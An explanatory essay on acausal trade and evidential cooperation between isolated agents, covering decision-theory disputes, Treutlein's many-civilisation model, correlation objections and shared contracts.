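In Armstrong's example of two sealed rooms, helping costs the agent in room 1 one painting, and being helped is worth three. Let *e* be the probability that the other room has an occupant, and *r* the amount by which the agent's own helping raises the probability that this occupant helps. An agent that helps can expect 3*er* more paintings from the other room than one that doesn't, so helping pays if

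3*er* > 1.

If *e* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5, the left side is 1.35 and the agent should help. If *e* is only 0.6 and *r* is unchanged, the left side is 0.9 and the agent should make its own paintings. Oesterheld derives the same condition for a partner who certainly exists.

A high probability that the occupant will help isn't enough. These are some possible occupants when *e* is 0.9:

| Occupant of the other room | Helps if the agent helps | Helps if the agent doesn't | *r* | 3*er* |
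|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 2.43 |
| Similar reasoner | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| Slightly similar reasoner | 50% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Unconditional helper | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The unconditional helper is a very good neighbour, but gives the agent no reason to help in return.

Learning what the other side has done can also reduce *r* to zero. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player in Hofstadter's game is about to post a card marked "cooperate" when a postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so the player switches to defection. The other players have heard similar predictions and have switched too. Defection would have been the better choice even if the postal worker had said that everyone else was cooperating. The players can avoid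 switching only by committing to cooperate before they hear the prediction, or by following a decision theory that has them act as if they had.

In Shafir and Tversky's studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Superrational reasoning or wishful thinking could explain the lower rate when they didn't know.

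A player who reads FairBot's code doesn't have this problem, because FairBot's move still depends on what the player submits.

### The dispute between decision theories

Whether *r* should count at all depends on one's theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would expect to accompany the best results, whether or not the action causes them, so the calculation above holds. It also holds under functional decision theory and its relatives, timeless and updateless decision theory, if the two agents run the same decision procedure.

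Causal decision theory rejects this argument for helping, because nothing an agent does in one room has any effect in the other. If the other occupant helps with probability *p*, the agent averages 3*ep* − 1 by helping and 3*ep* by not helping. Helping therefore leaves the agent 1 worse off on average, whatever *e* and *r* are. On this view, an agent's own helping may be evidence that its neighbour helps too, but that evidence isn't a reason to help.

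Critics of evidential reasoning often cite cases where it seems to give bad advice. In an example by Yudkowsky, people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew. Gum itself protects against abscesses, and among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Taken naively, evidential decision theory advises against gum because chewing is a sign of having the gene. Timeless decision theory recommends chewing because the gene isn't another copy of the person's reasoning. Some evidential theorists also recommend chewing, arguing that someone who decides by studying the statistics isn't acting on the urge the gene produces.

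Two isolated agents' choices could be correlated because evolution happened to make both agents generous, or because both worked through the same argument. Functional decision theory would take only the second kind of correlation into account.

Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. Their best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take only a closed box or also take a small sum beside it. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the player to take nothing else. In a survey published in 2014, about 30% of philosophers would take both, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed box. Experiments can't decide between the theories. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and does well, a causal theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have earned more.

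A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* says that nobody has a formal decision theory without serious flaws, and that nobody thought updateless reasoning was worth investigating for the field's first half century. This is a good reason not to be very confident that acausal trade makes sense.

Causal decision theory allows cooperation in some related cases. For example, an agent that learns it will be copied tomorrow can commit today to cooperate, because that commitment will cause its copies to cooperate. This doesn't help with agents that already exist elsewhere.

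Another participant in the same discussion thinks that causal decision theory also permits trade through simulations. Suppose an agent in room 1 assigns probability *s* to being in a simulation whose owner will make three paintings if the simulated agent helps. If it is in the simulation, its choice causes the reward. If helping means giving up the value of one painting either way, a causal reasoner should help when *s* is above one third, but it would be doing so because it might not be isolated.

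### Guessing what others want

An agent can't infer what its counterpart values from the fact that they reason similarly. The agent in room 1 needs the other to guess correctly that it wants paintings, because three unwanted statues would be worth nothing to it. With *e* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.5, helping is worthwhile only if the other agent gives the right kind of help at least 74% of the time.

Oesterheld suggests two ways to guess what agents elsewhere value. One is to study the people on Earth who accept superrationality, or humans in general, and assume that similar reasoners elsewhere have similar values, though this is a tiny sample from a single planet. The other is to study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and ask what values they would tend to produce elsewhere. He recommends combining the two by starting with human values and asking which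 of them evolution would also favour on other planets.

Only values that apply to distant places matter here. Many people who want cannabis to be legal would still be uneasy if their daughter smoked it, but their views about their daughter are of no use to a distant civilisation.

An agent also has reason not to "correct" other agents' values until they resemble its own. Oesterheld, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, could conclude that conservationists would agree with him if they thought about it more. By the same kind of reasoning, conservationists elsewhere could conclude that he would love wilderness if he spent more time looking at it, and he wouldn't want them to act on that.

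Superrational agents can cooperate even when they can't help the same agents who help them, as Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* argued. In a version by Oesterheld, players stand in a long line without knowing their positions, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. A player who gives should expect that the player before them, facing the same problem, probably gave too.

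If the players know their positions, the arrangement can unravel. The first player has nobody before them and keeps the $2. The second can foresee this and does the same, and so does each player after that. The players would have done better to commit before learning their positions.

### A model with many civilisations

The calculation for two rooms leaves out the possibility that the other occupant has the same values. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* includes this possibility in a model of cooperation between similar agents in distant parts of a large universe. Each player is a civilisation with a *type*, which specifies its values and what it can do. A civilisation knows its own type, *t*, and uses it to estimate the probability p(*t*′ | *t*) that any other civilisation has type *t*′.

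The model assumes that each civilisation's total payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all *n* civilisations. This excludes anyone who cares about, say, the average happiness in the universe. If *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what a civilisation of type *t*′ contributes to one of type *t*, the expected payoff for type *t* is

*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × the sum over all types *t*′ of p(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*).

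The first term is what the civilisation does for itself. The rest comes from everyone else, including others of its own type. If a painting-lover decides to make songs, it should expect other painting-lovers to do so too, and it will lose a painting for each one that does.

Cooperation can fail even with perfect correlation. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players are equally likely to be of the same type, with the same values, or of different types. A cooperative action gives 2 to both types, and a selfish action gives 3 to the player's own type and nothing to the other. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 from its own action and 2 from the other's, or 4 in total. If both are selfish, each gets 3 from its own action and, half the time, 3 from the other's, or 4.5 on average.

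With ten players, cooperation gives 20 and selfishness gives 16.5. (The paper's figures amount to 22 and 18, which are correct for eleven players.) Cooperation is better with more than three players, because what a player gives itself matters less as the number of players grows.

In a very large universe, that contribution hardly matters. If every painting-lover makes songs and every song-lover makes paintings, a painting-lover loses 1 for each other painting-lover and gains 3 for each song-lover. It therefore benefits if song-lovers make up more than a quarter of the other agents.

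### How much trade is left

The gains can shrink quickly when agents think that most others share their values. Treutlein works this out for two types of civilisation that divide their resources between both types' goals. These are the gains from trade, compared with each type pursuing only its own goals:

| Belief that another civilisation has the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, with a billion units of resources |
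|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, four times the resources achieve twice as much. The gains from trade then fall roughly with the square of the belief, which Armstrong called a "double decrease". Each side expects to find fewer partners, and those partners give less because they have the same doubt. Logarithmic returns level off much faster, so an agent with vast resources loses little by spending some of them on another's goals, and trade remains worthwhile under more doubt.

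None of this explains why the civilisations' choices are correlated. The model uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of *dependency equilibria*. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each player does at least as well by taking its expected action as by taking any other, given what its own action implies about the others' actions. In Armstrong's rooms, suppose both agents think there is a 99% chance that both will help and a 1% chance that neither will. An agent that helps then expects a payoff of 3 and one that doesn't expects 1, so mutual help is a dependency equilibrium.

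Treutlein proves that any definite plan that leaves every type at least as well off as an ordinary Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. But if the players' choices are independent, only the ordinary equilibria remain. So the model describes what correlated agents could achieve, though it doesn't establish that any real agents are correlated. Treutlein also has to assume that the agents can settle on the same compromise without talking, perhaps because one solution from bargaining theory stands out to all of them.

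### Is the correlation strong enough?

In a large universe, even very weak correlations with other agents can matter. Oesterheld imagines that 99.99% of agents aren't correlated with us at all. If a billion others are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate when we do, we can still expect 10 million more cooperators.

He adds that this is usually not a case of *Pascal's mugging*, where a huge reward outweighs the tiny probability of getting it. If each of a billion agents has a mostly independent 1% chance of being strongly correlated with us, the number who are is almost certain to be close to 10 million. This reply fails if the 1% reflects doubt about the whole theory, because then the chances aren't independent. Either the theory is right and most of the billion are strongly correlated with us, or it is wrong and none are.

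Large numbers also multiply the losses. Suppose the universe contains equally many painting-lovers and song-lovers. For a painting-lover, helping pays only if

3 × (correlation with song-lovers) > (correlation with painting-lovers).

A painting-lover should make paintings, however many agents there are, if its choice gives more than three times as much evidence about what other painting-lovers will choose as about what song-lovers will choose.

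DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks correlations may well be lopsided, and sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. This lopsidedness seems to be the most serious objection to evidential cooperation for anyone who already accepts evidential reasoning, because a larger universe doesn't weaken it.

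Oesterheld argued earlier that people with very different values can use the same decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, for example, agree that non-causal considerations matter but disagree about what is valuable. This suggests that an agent can have some correlated partners whose values differ from its own, but it doesn't show that the correlation with them is at least a third as strong.

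Correlations could also be negative, so that one agent's helping would be evidence that some others won't help. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent cooperates, we would naturally raise our estimate of how many others do. Negative correlations also can't be widespread. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always do the same thing.

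Nobody has measured these quantities, and small errors in them can have large consequences. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* notes that "one little piece of evidence" for or against an action gets multiplied across a possibly infinite universe. An agent that slightly misjudges which correlation is stronger could therefore be wrong about whether to help.

### An agent that expects to look cooperative

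Two isolated agents could each build a model of the other, instead of relying on similarity, and help only if they predict that the other will help. Oesterheld describes this as the usual mechanism of acausal trade. Each model has to include the other agent's model, which could lead to an endless loop, but programs such as FairBot show that agents can sometimes avoid it. Treutlein thinks that probably only superhuman AI systems could model each other this way, though he sees no sharp line between this and reasoning from similarity. Both require an agent to work out what another mind would conclude while that mind is trying to do the same.

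Isolated agents avoid some problems of ordinary program games. Nobody can show an isolated agent false code, because no message reaches it. It also doesn't need separate guarantees that the other agent's program is genuine, unchanged and in full control. It only needs to predict what the other agent will finally do, so its model of that agent has to account for any plan to rewrite or override the program.

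An agent could still expect the other side to model it as cooperative, and then cheat by making its own art. Suppose the other side's model predicts help with probability *h* if the agent will help and *m* if it will cheat. The agent then averages 3*eh* − 1 by helping and 3*em* by cheating. If *e* and *h are both 0.9 and *m* is 0.3, helping averages 1.43 and cheating 0.81. If *m* is 0.7 instead, cheating averages 1.89. With *e* at 0.9, helping is better only if *h* − *m*, which takes the place of *r*, is above about 0.37.

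A last-minute change of mind can't alter a model in another room, so a low *m* means that the model usually predicts which agents will change their minds. A causal reasoner will still cheat, because the model is already finished. An evidential reasoner has to treat its own temptation to cheat as evidence of what the model contains.

If the other side knows only that civilisations with telescopes tend to be generous, its model is too crude to distinguish an honest agent from a cheat, and it will make the same prediction for both. Then *h* equals *m*, and cheating gains a painting. The other side can work this out too, so it has no reason to help an agent it can model only crudely. A detailed model would include the agent's thought "they expect me to help, so I don't need to" and would predict the cheating that follows, so an agent modelled in this detail is wrong to expect that it can cheat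 and still look cooperative.

Both agents need good models of each other. If only the agent in room 2 can predict the other accurately, it can cheat without being foreseen by the agent in room 1, which should therefore expect it to cheat.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, analyzes games in which both sides predict perfectly. His method extends Hofstadter's reasoning to games where the players' positions differ. It repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than that player could guarantee. In Armstrong's rooms, each agent can guarantee 1 by making its own art, so the method first removes the two outcomes where someone gets 0, leaving only mutual help and mutual selfishness. Each agent can now guarantee 3 by helping, so the method then removes mutual selfishness. In other games, it sometimes leaves no outcome at all.

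Fourny notes that the agents only need to believe that they predict each other perfectly. But if the belief is false, an agent might help and get nothing in return.

Agents that rely on similarity also face a temptation to exempt themselves from cooperating. In an example by Oesterheld, a player called Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But a similar player called Dana will make an exception for Dana, and if everyone does this, nobody cooperates. Half-hearted help fails for the same reason, because it is evidence that others are half-hearted too. The argument is weaker if an agent has a reason to cheat that few others share, since its choice is then weak evidence of what they will do.

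Rewriting itself doesn't help an agent defect while others cooperate. An agent might want to become a program that does the opposite of what others do, so that its own defection would imply their cooperation. Oesterheld compares this to promising to output the 100th digit of π and then outputting 6 in the hope of making that digit a 6. If the agent was correlated with others beforehand, they will probably rewrite themselves too, and if it wasn't, it gains nothing from the change.

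### Too many partners to simulate

A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* objects that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Each civilisation could instead simulate a sample and base its trades on the statistics. But a civilisation could then receive help without giving any, because most of those helping it would never have simulated it. If enough civilisations did this, trade could break down.

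Another participant replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate each one. A civilisation then has a reason to be honest if those simulating it give enough help in return. Civilisations that don't simulate it base their help on averages, which one cheat barely changes, so any reason to be honest towards them must again come from similarity.

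Even one simulation may take too many resources. An agent can't run a complete copy of another agent as large as itself and still have any left for anything else.

One proposed solution is for agents to model a simple shared contract instead of each other. The contract is a small program to which many agents give control over one narrow matter. Its output doesn't depend on who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is 40 on every computer. Laws and social norms work in a similar way, since they guide a small part of many people's behaviour without anyone having to understand those people fully. For Armstrong's rooms, the contract could be:

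```
if the materials here are better for the other's art: make the other's art
otherwise: make your own
```

Any agent can work out what this program does. More ambitious contracts would require reasoning about many possible situations at once and choosing a general policy for all of them, but still not a detailed model of any particular partner.

A sceptic asked how anyone could know that a huge, messy agent would obey the contract rather than laugh at those who did. The contract's defender replied that an agent only has to follow it, and that the contract can account for how many such agents there are without identifying them.

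The contract only partly answers the sceptic. It solves the predictability problem, because its text is short and everyone can run it, but not the control problem. An agent that obeys only if it expects to gain still has to estimate *r*, which here is how strongly its own obedience is evidence that others will obey. An agent that obeys regardless is an unconditional helper, and gives other agents no reason to obey in return.
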